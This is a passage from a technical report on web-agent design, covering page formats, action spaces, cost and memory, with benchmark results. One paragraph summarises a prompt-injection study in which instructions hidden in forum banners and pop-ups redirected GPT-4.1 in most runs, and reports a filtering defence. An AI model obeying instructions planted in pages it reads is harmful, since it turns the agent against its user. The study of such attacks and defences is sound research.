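In April 2026, Enomoto and colleagues tested whether shortening the page helps at all. They ran 11 models in 15 configurations on 330 WorkArena tasks, with a limit of 15 steps per task. They varied only the format of the page, and the agents always named elements by number. The table gives success rates in per cent and the change from tree to HTML in percentage points. "Effort" and "budget" refer to how much the model may think before acting, and a dash marks models that can't read images.

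| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 | 24.8 |
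| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 | 33.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 | – |
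| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 | – |

Each score has a sampling error of at most about 3 points, so chance can't explain the largest changes in either direction.

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that HTML suits stronger models and the tree suits weaker ones. But they treat closed models as the stronger ones, and general strength does not predict the effect very well. With the tree, Gemini 2.5 Flash on its large budget and gpt-oss-20b at high effort score about the same, at 45.5% and 46.4%. With HTML, Gemini leads by 29 points. The two models probably differ in how well they handle long inputs. The gpt-oss and Llama models also accept only about 128,000 tokens, and WorkArena's longest pages are several times that length, so the scaffold may have had to cut some pages for these models.

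Among the models that did better with HTML, more thinking increased the gain. GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML at low effort and 17.5 at high effort, and Gemini's gain rose from 6.0 to 11.2. Thinking helped gpt-oss-20b mostly with the tree, the shorter version of the page, raising its score from 20.0% to 46.4%, compared with 18.2% to 27.6% with HTML.

Part of the difference comes from how the scaffold formats the page. In the main comparison, the tree used indentation to show which element contains which, while the HTML used tags. When Enomoto and colleagues wrote the tree with tags as well, GPT-5.1 completed 60.0% of the tasks with it, which cut HTML's advantage from 17.5 points to 13.3. When both formats used indentation, Gemini's HTML score fell from 56.7% to 48.2%, only 2.7 points above its score with the tree. The two gpt-oss models did much worse with HTML than with the tree in either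 style. Adding tags seems to be an easy way to improve the tree. It raised scores by 2 to 4 points for each of the three models tested with both versions, though a gain that small could be chance for any one of them.

The effect also varied widely by task type. With HTML, GPT-5.1 at high effort completed 29 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks and 10 more of the 40 chart-reading tasks, but 6 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 39 filtering tasks and no sorting tasks. The losses of gpt-oss-20b were mostly outside filtering and sorting, with 37 fewer of the 90 catalogue orders and 18 fewer of the 50 forms. A benchmark consisting mainly of forms and orders would have shown little or no benefit from HTML, even for GPT-5.1. All of these tasks run on one platform, so results may differ on other websites.

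### Why HTML helped some models

To look for causes, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that the browser rejected. GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer of these errors in total with HTML than with the tree, while gpt-oss-20b made more.

One of the two kinds of error that stand out is naming an element that doesn't exist. These errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b when it read HTML but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. They also rose for Gemini on its small thinking budget, but not on its large one. A model apparently sometimes makes up a number when it has to find one among tens of thousands of tokens, and either a better model or more thinking prevents this.

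The other kind of error is a click that lands on something overlapping the target, like the cookie notice in the kettle refund. HTML reduced these errors for every model in the analysis, especially the stronger ones. The HTML that Enomoto and colleagues used included layout information that the tree lacked, such as the z-index, a number that determines which of two overlapping elements is on top. They suggest that the stronger models used this information to work out which elements covered others.

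The experiment therefore compares a long page that contains layout data with a short page that doesn't, so it can't show that length itself helps. Adding the z-index to the tree, or removing it from the HTML, would separate the effect of length from that of layout data, but Enomoto and colleagues acknowledge that they did neither. If a tree with the z-index worked as well as HTML, developers could get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

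A later paper by the same team, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what models use on a page. The team took successful runs, deleted information from the page at one step and checked whether the agent then failed, looking for the smallest set of deletions that causes failure. They found such a set at 59 of the 321 WorkArena steps they sampled. Although the pages were very long, these sets contained an average of 1.9 items, where an item is an element's text, its tag or one of its attributes.

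Text was the most important kind of information on WorkArena, followed by the attribute that holds a field's current content. The other attributes in the top five were the element's id, its class, whether an option is selected and what happens on a click. None of these directly gives the stacking order, which casts some doubt on layout as the main reason HTML helps. Layout could still be the main reason, because the researchers tested only information that the agents had reported using, and an agent may rely on layout without reporting it.

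### What shortening gains and costs

The same data provide a quick test for any method that shortens HTML by deleting parts of it. Enomoto and colleagues define a method's coverage as the share of examples in which the shortened page still contains the whole of the smallest set:

Coverage(R) = (number of examples where X ⊆ R(H)) / (number of all examples)

H is the full page, R(H) is the shortened page and X is the smallest set. Coverage correlated strongly with the success rate, even among methods that shortened the page by the same amount. Calculating it for every method on WorkArena took 48 minutes, compared with 232 hours for running the agents.

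The researchers also timed each method. The table shows how long some of them took to shorten one WorkArena page.

| Method | Seconds per page |
|---|---|
| Pruning program optimised for WorkArena | 0.1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.1 |
| Keeping only HTML elements that appear in the tree | 0.3 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 3.0 |
| Prune4Web | 28.3 |
| FocusAgent | 105.7 |

With the full HTML, a step took 65.7 seconds, including the main model's reply. FocusAgent therefore took longer to shorten the page than the agent took to read the full page and act. But this version of FocusAgent was much heavier than the original, because it read the full HTML instead of the tree and used Qwen3.5-397B for selection instead of a model like GPT-4.1-mini. Prune4Web also ran with that large model, although its developers had shown that a tiny one is enough. The timings are a good reason not to use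 a huge model for selection, but they are weak evidence of how fast either method is as published.

The fastest useful method was a pruning program that another language model had improved by trial and error, keeping changes that raised coverage on training examples from the same benchmark. It cut pages to about a fifth of their length and the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3.5-122B, kept 84% of its original success rate, and no other method did better at that length. The exact loss in success rate is uncertain because the test had only 33 tasks, each run twice.

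An optimised program may also fail on other websites. Removing text lowered coverage by 59.5% on WebLinx, a benchmark of single steps on a range of sites, and by 30.5% on WorkArena, where ids and classes matter more. Keyword search did about as well as search by meaning on WebLinx but worse on WorkArena.

A strong model can still benefit from a shorter page if the scaffold preserves the page's organisation. *Region4Web* uses small trained models to divide the accessibility tree into regions, such as a product list or a search filter, and to describe the purpose of each. The main model then picks which regions to read in full and gets only the descriptions of the others, much as in Hwang and colleagues' WebChallenger. On WebArena, this raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 45.2% to 47.5% and shortened the page by 30%. Three other models gained between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Any one of these gains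 could be due to chance, but it's less likely that all four are.

In a smaller test on 165 tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% with the full tree, 53.9% with regions and 46.1% when the scaffold selected individual elements. These results are consistent with Enomoto and colleagues' results for HTML, because in both cases GPT-5.1 did better when it received information that the plain tree lacks, either layout data or a description of what each part of the page is for.

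Deleting text can also protect an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page. Kerboua and colleagues placed such instructions in banners and pop-ups on WebArena's forum. GPT-4.1 followed the instructions in pop-ups in 90.4% of runs with the full tree, but in only 1.0% with a version of FocusAgent that warned the selecting model about attacks. The agent still completed only 2.0% of the tasks, because the selecting model had deleted the pop-up from the tree, including its close button, while the pop-up stayed on the screen and blocked everything behind it. Against banners, which don't block the page, the same method cut successful attacks from 32.4% to 0.9% and raised task success from 34.8% to 42.1%.

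### Text, screenshots or both

A screenshot shows which page elements cover others, and it adds little to the input. In Enomoto and colleagues' experiment, adding one to the tree raised the score in seven of the eight configurations that accept images, by at most 6.7 points. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with the tree and a screenshot, close to its 57.9% with HTML, and used about an eighth of the input tokens. At high effort, however, it scored almost 14 points higher with HTML. Enomoto and colleagues did not test screenshots alone or HTML with screenshots.

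The screenshot mattered more in Yuan and colleagues' WebForge experiment, where both Gemini models scored about 16 points higher with it. The reason may simply be that WorkArena's forms and tables are easier to describe in text than WebForge's pages.

Small general models do badly with screenshots alone. Ishmam and Marino tested three open models on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 24.3% of the tasks with HTML, 23.0% with the tree and 0.6% with plain screenshots. Gemma-3-12B completed 15.3%, 18.3% and 8.8%. Drawing numbered boxes on the screenshots helped Qwen considerably, but its score then ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs, while its score with the tree varied by about 8 points. Redesigning a website changes its appearance more than its underlying text, so agents that read text are less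 likely to break.

On desktop software, *A11y-Compressor* similarly found no type of application in which an agent with screenshots did better than one with the tree. *Beyond Pixels* compared thinned-out HTML with labelled screenshots for GPT-4o on the web. GPT-4o scored 5.8 points higher with the HTML, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −13.6 to +26.0, so either format could be much better. Removing the image but keeping its accompanying text made no significant difference either.

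This evidence does not show that screenshots are a poor format for models trained to use them. GPT-5.4 got its high score on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots, and *Surfer 2* uses unaltered screenshots on the grounds that text-based agents struggle where visual layout matters. A small model like Qwen3-VL-8B may well understand the screenshot but be unable to specify the right point on it.

Screenshots also have a practical advantage. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses them by default because they are available everywhere, whereas many applications don't provide a clean description of their elements.

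Adding the tree to a screenshot may help little for models that read images well. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested this with recent models on 100 tasks in engineering software. Adding the tree raised Kimi K3's score, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and left GPT-5.6 Sol's almost unchanged, at 29.1 compared with 29.8. The effect again depended on the model, though engineering software is very different from a web shop.

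### Choosing a format

Across all 15 configurations in Enomoto and colleagues' table, the average score is 35.8% with the tree and 35.1% with HTML. Splitting the variance as before attributes 92% to the model, 8% to the interaction between model and format, and almost none to the format itself. The format still matters to a developer working with a particular model, because GPT-5.1 scored 17.5 points lower with one format and gpt-oss-20b scored 18.8 points lower with the other.

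With a large enough reasoning budget, models like GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefit enough from HTML with layout data to justify the longer input on pages where the agent has to filter lists. For GPT-5.1, this is also true of tasks that involve sorting or charts. On forms and catalogue orders, the same models do about as well with the accessibility tree, which takes roughly an eighth of the input. Smaller open models should get the tree, or a selection from it if the developer has checked that the selection doesn't leave out too much. Training a rewriting model or optimising a pruning program makes most sense for an agent that works on the same website every day. Computer-use models should get the screenshots they were trained on, and other models that read images will also need screenshots for canvas-based applications such as Figma.

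The scaffold could supply the tree by default and switch to HTML after a click fails because something is in the way. The system in *Region4Web* already leaves a similar choice to the model. It lets the model request every region of the current page in full, which GPT-5.1 did in 38.1% of tasks.

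## Which actions should the agent be allowed to take?

The model can act on a page only through the commands the scaffold accepts, which make up the agent's action space. A command can be as small as a click at one point on the screen or as large as a program that completes the whole task. Larger commands save steps, and in recent tests they have usually saved money too. They raise the success rate a lot for agents that browse badly, but much less for those that browse well.

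### One refund in four action spaces

Suppose the refund form for the broken kettle has fields for the order number, an email address and a reason chosen from a drop-down list.

An agent that works with screen coordinates clicks "My Account", reads the order number there and clicks the link to the form. It clicks the order box, types the number, clicks the email box, types the address, opens the list, clicks a reason and clicks "Submit". For seven of these nine actions, the model has to give the right point on the screen.

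When actions operate on page elements, the model gives an element's number and the scaffold locates the element. One command can now select a box and type into it, and another can choose an option from the list, so the task takes six actions.

A combined action performs several of these operations in one step. After opening the form with two clicks, the model calls a function such as `fill_form` with all three values, and the function fills in the fields and submits the form. The agent needs only three actions, but a developer or another model must write the function beforehand.

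The fourth option is to write code that uses the shop's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a website accepts from other programs. The agent requests the list of orders and then sends a request to create the refund, without opening the form.

| Action space | Actions | What the model must identify | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 9 | A point on the screen for each click | Clicking beside the target, typing into the wrong box |
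| Page elements | 6 | The number of each element | Naming the wrong element, missing that a field stayed empty |
| Combined actions | 3 | The right function and its values | Calling a function that no longer fits the page |
| Code and API | 2 | The right request and its parameters | Sending a malformed request, reading only the first page of results |

The counts are for runs in which nothing goes wrong and the agent already knows the API. They leave out scrolling, which the coordinate agent needs whenever a button is below the bottom of the window.

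### Why fewer steps can help

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 98% reliability per step, it completes 82% of 10-step tasks (0.98¹⁰) but only 55% of 30-step tasks (0.98³⁰). At that reliability, it would complete the refund 83% of the time if it took nine actions and 96% if it took two.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a larger action does more work and may fail more often. In the example, `fill_form` replaces four operations on page elements. It improves the agent's chances only if it succeeds more than 92% of the time, which is the chance that all four operations succeed (0.98⁴).

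Real steps aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands one website will make many errors there and few elsewhere. If its reliability per step is 100% on half of the tasks and 96% on the other half, the average is still 98%, but it completes 65% of 30-step tasks instead of 55%. Agents also notice some of their mistakes. An agent that repairs half of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 99% per step and completes 74% of 30-step tasks, though the repairs take additional steps. Agents can even succeed more often while taking more steps, as AgentOccam did when Yang and colleagues shortened its list of commands.

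### Batches, coordinates and coarse actions

In 2024, Drouin and colleagues tested whether letting the model send several actions at once helps. On WorkArena, this lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 45.5% to 40.6% and Llama 3's from 20.0% to 17.6%, and raised GPT-3.5's from 8.5% to 9.4%. Each change could be due to chance. The lack of a clear gain is still surprising, because the agents had only 15 steps per task and some WorkArena tasks need more than 15 single actions. One possible reason is that the model can't see how the page changes between the actions in a batch. Some WorkArena forms hide fields or make them required depending on what the agent has entered in others.

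They also let GPT-4o use screen coordinates in addition to element numbers. Its score rose from 68.2% to 72.6% on MiniWoB, a set of 125 toy tasks, some of which require clicking at a certain position in a drawing. On WorkArena, its score fell from 45.5% to 41.2%. The change also added each element's position to the page text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new actions. Still, the results suggest that coordinates are useful mainly where there is no element to select.

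A more recent agent uses coarser commands. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) argues that very small actions produce long histories that distract the model, while very large ones can't cope with unexpected page layouts. Its agent therefore has a command that scrolls directly to a named element rather than by a number of pixels, which could take tens of repetitions.

The agent completed 74.4% of WebArena's tasks, and 75.7% with more computing, a gain of only 1.3 points. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, the additional computing raised its score from 76.5% to 80.4%. People completed 78.2% of those tasks, four fewer than the agent did with more computing. The scaffold used the additional computing partly to sample several candidate actions at each step, usually no more than five, and execute the most common one. This makes each step more reliable but doesn't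 reduce the number of steps.

How much the coarse actions contributed is unknown. Oyamada and colleagues compared 39 versions of the scaffold, but these differed in what the model saw of the page and of earlier steps, not in which actions it could take. The scores also aren't directly comparable with other WebArena results, because three people corrected the automatic judgments.

### ERP-Bench

The most direct comparison of action spaces so far is ERP-Bench, from May 2026. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses it to compare agents that act through code, page elements or pixels on the same 300 business tasks. The tasks run in Odoo, an open-source program that companies use to manage sales, purchasing, stock and production.

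In one of the easy tasks, four customers want a total of 32 office privacy panels, and the warehouse has 27. Two of the four suppliers deliver too late, and a third charges too much for the purchase to meet the required profit margin. The fourth has a minimum order of 11 panels. The reference solution records the four customer orders and buys 11 panels from the fourth supplier, although only five are missing.

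The same program grades all the agents by checking Odoo's database at the end of the run, regardless of how the agent did the task. It makes an average of 84 checks per task. A plan can be somewhat worse than optimal and still pass. For instance, GPT-5.5 passed 43.4% of its attempts with code but found a fully optimal plan in 36.5%.

All three scaffolds use the same basic agent software, and each attempt is limited to one hour and 400 turns. The coding agent can read and write files, run shell commands and send requests to Odoo's API. The page-element agent reads the accessibility tree and can send up to seven actions at once. The pixel agent gets screenshots and can send up to 16 mouse and keyboard actions at once.

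| Model | Actions | Attempts | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Code | 1,500 | 43.4 | 73.0 | $5.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Page elements | 1,500 | 9.7 | 23.7 | $17.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Pixels | 1,500 | 7.9 | 16.7 | $16.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Code | 1,500 | 30.8 | 60.7 | $5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Page elements | 1,500 | 28.8 | 44.3 | $76.88 |
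| Claude Opus 4.7 | Pixels | 1,500 | 23.7 | 38.3 | $32.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | Code | 1,500 | 35.8 | 63.3 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | Page elements | 1,500 | 2.4 | 12.0 | – |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Pixels | 540 (stopped) | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Code | 1,500 | 9.1 | 20.3 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Page elements | 1,500 | 1.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Pixels | 619 (stopped) | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

GLM-5.1 can't read images, so Rana and Ivanov replaced it with GLM-5V-Turbo for the pixel runs. The drop from 2.4% to zero may come from that change of model. They stopped both open models' pixel runs early because the agents weren't completing anything. More than a third of those attempts also ended in a run error, so the zeros may partly reflect faulty software. Rana and Ivanov give dollar costs for the two proprietary models, but code offered the best balance of cost and success for every model.

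Every model scored highest with code, but by very different margins. Switching from code to page elements lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost 34 points and Claude's by only 2. GPT-5.5 led with code, while Claude led by a wide margin with page elements and pixels. Across the four models that ran with both code and page elements, the scaffold accounted for 39% of the variance in successful attempts, the model for 38% and the interaction between them for 23%.

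Claude's 2-point difference makes browsing look better than it was. Over five attempts, Claude solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once with code and 44.3% with page elements, so its browser successes came from repeatedly solving a smaller set of tasks. Those successes also cost 14 times as much as the ones with code. The pixel agent cost Claude less than half as much as the page-element agent, possibly because Odoo's accessibility trees are longer than a screenshot.

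When agents used page elements, 66% of their failed runs broke a rule about customer orders, such as recording the right product and quantity, compared with 13% when they used code. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the product line of an order was still blank but went on to the next order without fixing it. Coding agents more often failed at planning. GLM-5.1, for example, scheduled production before the parts could arrive.

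Difficulty also hurt the browser agents proportionally more. From the easy tasks to the hard ones, the share solved in five attempts fell from 70.5% to 22.3% with code, and from 46.5% to 7.7% with page elements. This fits the step calculation if harder tasks require many more clicks, though they also require better planning.

Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that these agents differ in more than their action space. The coding agent can write a short program to find the cheapest supplier, whereas the browser agents have no tool for calculations. Some of the coding agent's advantage may therefore come from being able to run calculations. A fairer test would give all three agents the same calculation tool and let only one of them use Odoo's API.

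### A smaller gap on simpler tasks

Another comparison, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference in success between a coding agent and a web agent. It used 729 tasks on the office platform ServiceNow, the code-hosting site GitLab and the business software ERPNext. The coding agent called each platform's API from a terminal, while the web agent operated the pages through a browser. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the average cost per task in brackets.

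| Model | Web agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2 ($3.29) | 72.7 ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9 ($3.97) | 78.7 ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 ($0.43) | 73.5 ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9 ($0.69) | 77.5 ($0.09) |

Only Gemini clearly did better with code, but the web agent cost two to eight times as much as the coding agent with every model. With all four models, the web agent scored higher than the coding agent on GitLab and lower on ServiceNow.

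These tasks range from looking up a record to multi-step workflows, and most are probably simpler than ERP-Bench's production plans. The web agent also had more options than ERP-Bench's agent, since it could take screenshots and run JavaScript in the page. Either difference could explain why browsing worked so much better here. GPT-5.4 did no worse overall with the browser, so its successor's poor result in ERP-Bench is probably due more to that scaffold and those tasks than to a general weakness in OpenAI's models.

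### Browsing and APIs on WebArena

Replacing clicks with API calls became a popular idea after *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on WebArena with GPT-4o. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, an agent restricted to APIs completed 29.2%, and a hybrid that could do both completed 38.9%.

One task is to count the changes a certain user has made to a project on the code-hosting site. The browsing agent opened the list of changes, scrolled until it ran out of steps, and then answered zero. The API agent requested the list and counted the user's entries with three lines of Python.

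Savings like this were not typical. The API agent averaged 7.8 steps per task, compared with 8.4 for the browsing agent. Tasks that the API could solve needed only about two calls, but the agent spent most of its steps looking up documentation, correcting errors and checking its results. Since the number of steps hardly changed, most of the gain must have come from more reliable steps or better access to data. The API agent cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for browsing, because the descriptions of hundreds of possible requests made its input much longer.

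The quality of each site's API made a large difference to scores. On the code-hosting site, which has 988 documented types of request, scores rose from 12.8% with browsing to 43.9% with the API. On the shop's administration system, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent (20.3% versus 22.0%), but the hybrid scored 41.2%. In a sample of 100 tasks from the whole benchmark, half were impossible with the APIs alone.

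Tests of newer models show how much the result depended on GPT-4o's poor browsing. In Bechard and colleagues' GitLab test, which used adapted WebArena tasks, all four web agents scored above 81%.

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. It tested Song's hybrid scaffold with and without APIs. It also tested WALT, a scaffold that adds combined actions to an ordinary browsing agent, with and without those actions, which GPT-5-mini had written after exploring the sites. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on WebArena's single-site tasks.

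| Model | Song's scaffold, browsing only | Song's scaffold with APIs | WALT, browsing only | WALT with combined actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 | 38.9 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 | 31.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 28.6 |

The APIs raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points, but every model did even better browsing in WALT without APIs. WALT shows the model a screenshot along with the page's structure, and the two scaffolds differ in other ways, so it isn't clear from the table which feature helped. The results do show that an API can look indispensable when the alternative is a weak browsing agent. A developer with such an agent might gain as much by improving how it browses, which would also help on sites without an API.

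GPT-5-mini wrote the combined actions, and they helped the three models that browsed worse than it did. They made no difference to GPT-5-mini's own score and slightly lowered GPT-5's. Lou and colleagues conclude that such actions pass on ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. When GPT-5 wrote the actions instead, GPT-5-mini's score on the forum rose from 38.6% to 43.0%. This fits their conclusion, but a gain of that size on about 100 tasks could be chance.

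A combined action can also do too much. SkillWeaver, a third scaffold in the study, has functions such as `search_and_mark_onsale`, which performs a whole task in one call. The agents never used a large share of these functions, but the function descriptions still took up space in the model's input. Lou and colleagues recommend using functions for predictable operations, such as running a search, and letting the model decide what to do with the results. By that standard, `fill_form` is a sensible function for the refund, as long as it leaves the choice of order and reason to the model.

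### Websites that offer tools to agents

Some websites now offer functions made for agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compares agents that use such functions with agents that use ordinary pages, in four test shops built for the study. Four models were tested on 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. Averaged over the models, the agent that used pages completed 57% of the tasks, and took 291 seconds and cost $0.52 per task. The agent that used MCP functions completed 62%, and took 62 seconds and cost $0.27 per task.

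Some of the 5-point gain may come from the functions' better search engine, which matched products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. Search mattered less on the 15 tasks that involved filling a basket or paying, and there, which method did better depended on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 through the pages but 73% through MCP, whereas GPT-5 completed 67% through the pages and 93% through MCP. The time savings are easier to credit to the functions, because the browsing agent needed an average of 23 steps per task.

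Agents with more functions don't necessarily complete more tasks. Bechard and colleagues also tested agents that could use only ready-made MCP functions. On ServiceNow, these agents had 83 functions and completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no function for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. On ERPNext, the agents had only seven functions, but these could create, read and change any type of record, and their success rates were more than three times as high.

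WebMCP, a proposal from 2025, would let a page provide its functions in JavaScript so that an agent could call them in the user's open browser. The similarly named paper *webMCP* (2025) tests a slightly different idea, pages that contain structured descriptions for agents. It reports 67.6% fewer tokens on average and almost unchanged answer quality (97.9%, compared with 98.8% for the baseline). Both ideas require website owners to do extra work for agents.

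### When the task itself changes

A customer gets the same refund whether the agent clicks a button or sends a request, but these are different tasks when measuring how well agents use websites. The coding agent, which sends the request, doesn't have to find the form, read its labels or click the right button, and this kind of navigation is a large part of what WebArena tests.

The equation from the start of this report helps to distinguish changes to the scaffold from changes to the website. A scaffold can change g, the rule that turns the model's text into an operation, without changing what the website accepts. Examples include scrolling to an element or filling a form with one command, and using GitLab's API, which GitLab offers to everyone. Adding new requests to the website, however, changes the site itself.

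The API for WebArena's forum supported only 18 types of request and lacked basic functions such as voting on posts, so Song and colleagues wrote 13 more. The API agent's score on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%, but on a website the researchers had changed for their agent. Their main finding doesn't depend on this change, since without the forum tasks the hybrid agent still completes about 37% of the benchmark and the browsing agent about 15%.

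Even when a site has an API, an ordinary user may not be able to use it. Song and colleagues gave their agents an access token for each site. A customer would have to obtain one, and many companies don't offer them. The paper also mentions that Amazon has no API for shopping. An agent that does well with APIs on WebArena could therefore be useless for returning a kettle to a shop that has only a web page.

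A comparison of scaffolds is fairest when every agent has the same access to the site. If one agent may use the API, the others should be allowed to use it too, even if their developers choose not to. Reports should list scores with and without API access separately, because only the scores without it apply to most websites.

The hybrid is the safer choice for a product. Song's hybrid agent used both browsing and API calls in 78% of the tasks. One task was to delete all negative reviews of an item, but the shop's API had no request for deleting reviews. The agent looked up the item's address through the API, then opened the page and deleted the reviews by clicking. Where no API exists, page elements are a sensible default for general models, which also did better with them than with screenshots alone on WebPageBench. Coordinates are still needed for canvases and for computer-use models.

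## What should the agent remember?

An agent remembers only what the scaffold puts back into the model's input. Within-task memory comes from earlier steps of the same task. Cross-task memory comes from procedures or notes that the scaffold saves from earlier tasks and gives the model in new ones. On short web tasks, within-task memory has raised scores by about 4 points on average, and it probably matters more on long ones. Cross-task memory more than doubled one agent's WebArena score in 2024, but it gave a stronger agent little or no benefit in a 2026 re-test.

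### Carrying earlier steps forward

According to *AMBER* (2026), a study of long web tasks, memory within a task has to preserve important information and keep track of progress. In the kettle refund, the order number is information, and whether the agent has already submitted the form is progress. An agent that forgets it has submitted the form may request the refund twice.

The simplest option is to give the model every earlier page in full. This loses nothing, but the input soon becomes long, and Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that models recall information less reliably from the middle of a long input. A sliding window keeps only the latest few pages, which limits the length but drops older pages even when they matter.

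The scaffold can also keep only the changes from one page to the next. This saves the most space when an action changes little, such as opening a menu or filling in a box. It saves little when a click loads a new page, because nearly everything changes.

Summaries can be shorter still, but Du warns of "summarization drift", in which rare details disappear as a model repeatedly summarises its own summaries. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the order number, the number has a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites. Notes avoid this problem because the model records a fact once and the scaffold keeps it unchanged. AgentOccam's selective history does the same with page elements that the model marks as important.

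With summaries, notes and selected elements, however, the model has to choose what to keep before it has seen what later steps require. When it processes the account page, it may not yet have seen that the refund form requires an order number.

### How the input grows

Enomoto and colleagues measured GPT-5.1's average input per step on WorkArena. With only the current page's accessibility tree, the input was 6,720 tokens. Adding up to nine earlier pages raised it to 39,011 tokens, while adding only the changes from those steps raised it to 13,670. The earlier pages added 32,291 tokens, or about 4.8 pages' worth. The average is well below nine pages because early steps have few pages before them. The changes added 6,950 tokens, or about 1,450 per earlier step, which is roughly a fifth of a page.

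Let P be the length of a page and d the length of a change. At step t, the input is tP tokens if the scaffold keeps every page in full, and P + (t − 1)d tokens if it keeps the current page and the earlier changes. Over n steps, the totals are:

Full pages: P × n(n + 1)/2

Changes only: nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

The table applies this to a 20-step task, with P = 6,720, d = 1,450 and a price of $2 per million input tokens.

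| What the model receives | Tokens at step 20 | Tokens over 20 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page only | 6,720 | 134,400 | $0.27 |
| Current page and all earlier changes | 34,270 | 409,900 | $0.82 |
| Current page and last four pages | 33,600 | 604,800 | $1.21 |
| Current page and all earlier pages | 134,400 | 1,411,200 | $2.82 |

Keeping only the changes slows the growth, but the total still rises with the square of the number of steps. Twenty full HTML pages of average length would take 1.13 million tokens, too many even for a model that accepts a million.

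This estimate of d comes from WorkArena. In the kettle refund, where most steps load a new page, d would be much closer to P.

### The history experiment

Enomoto and colleagues tested whether this extra input is worth including. They ran nine model configurations on WorkArena's 330 tasks, always providing the accessibility tree and varying only the history. The table gives success rates in per cent.

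| Model | No history | Last 4 pages | Last 9 pages | Last 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
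| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 33.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Average | 40.6 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

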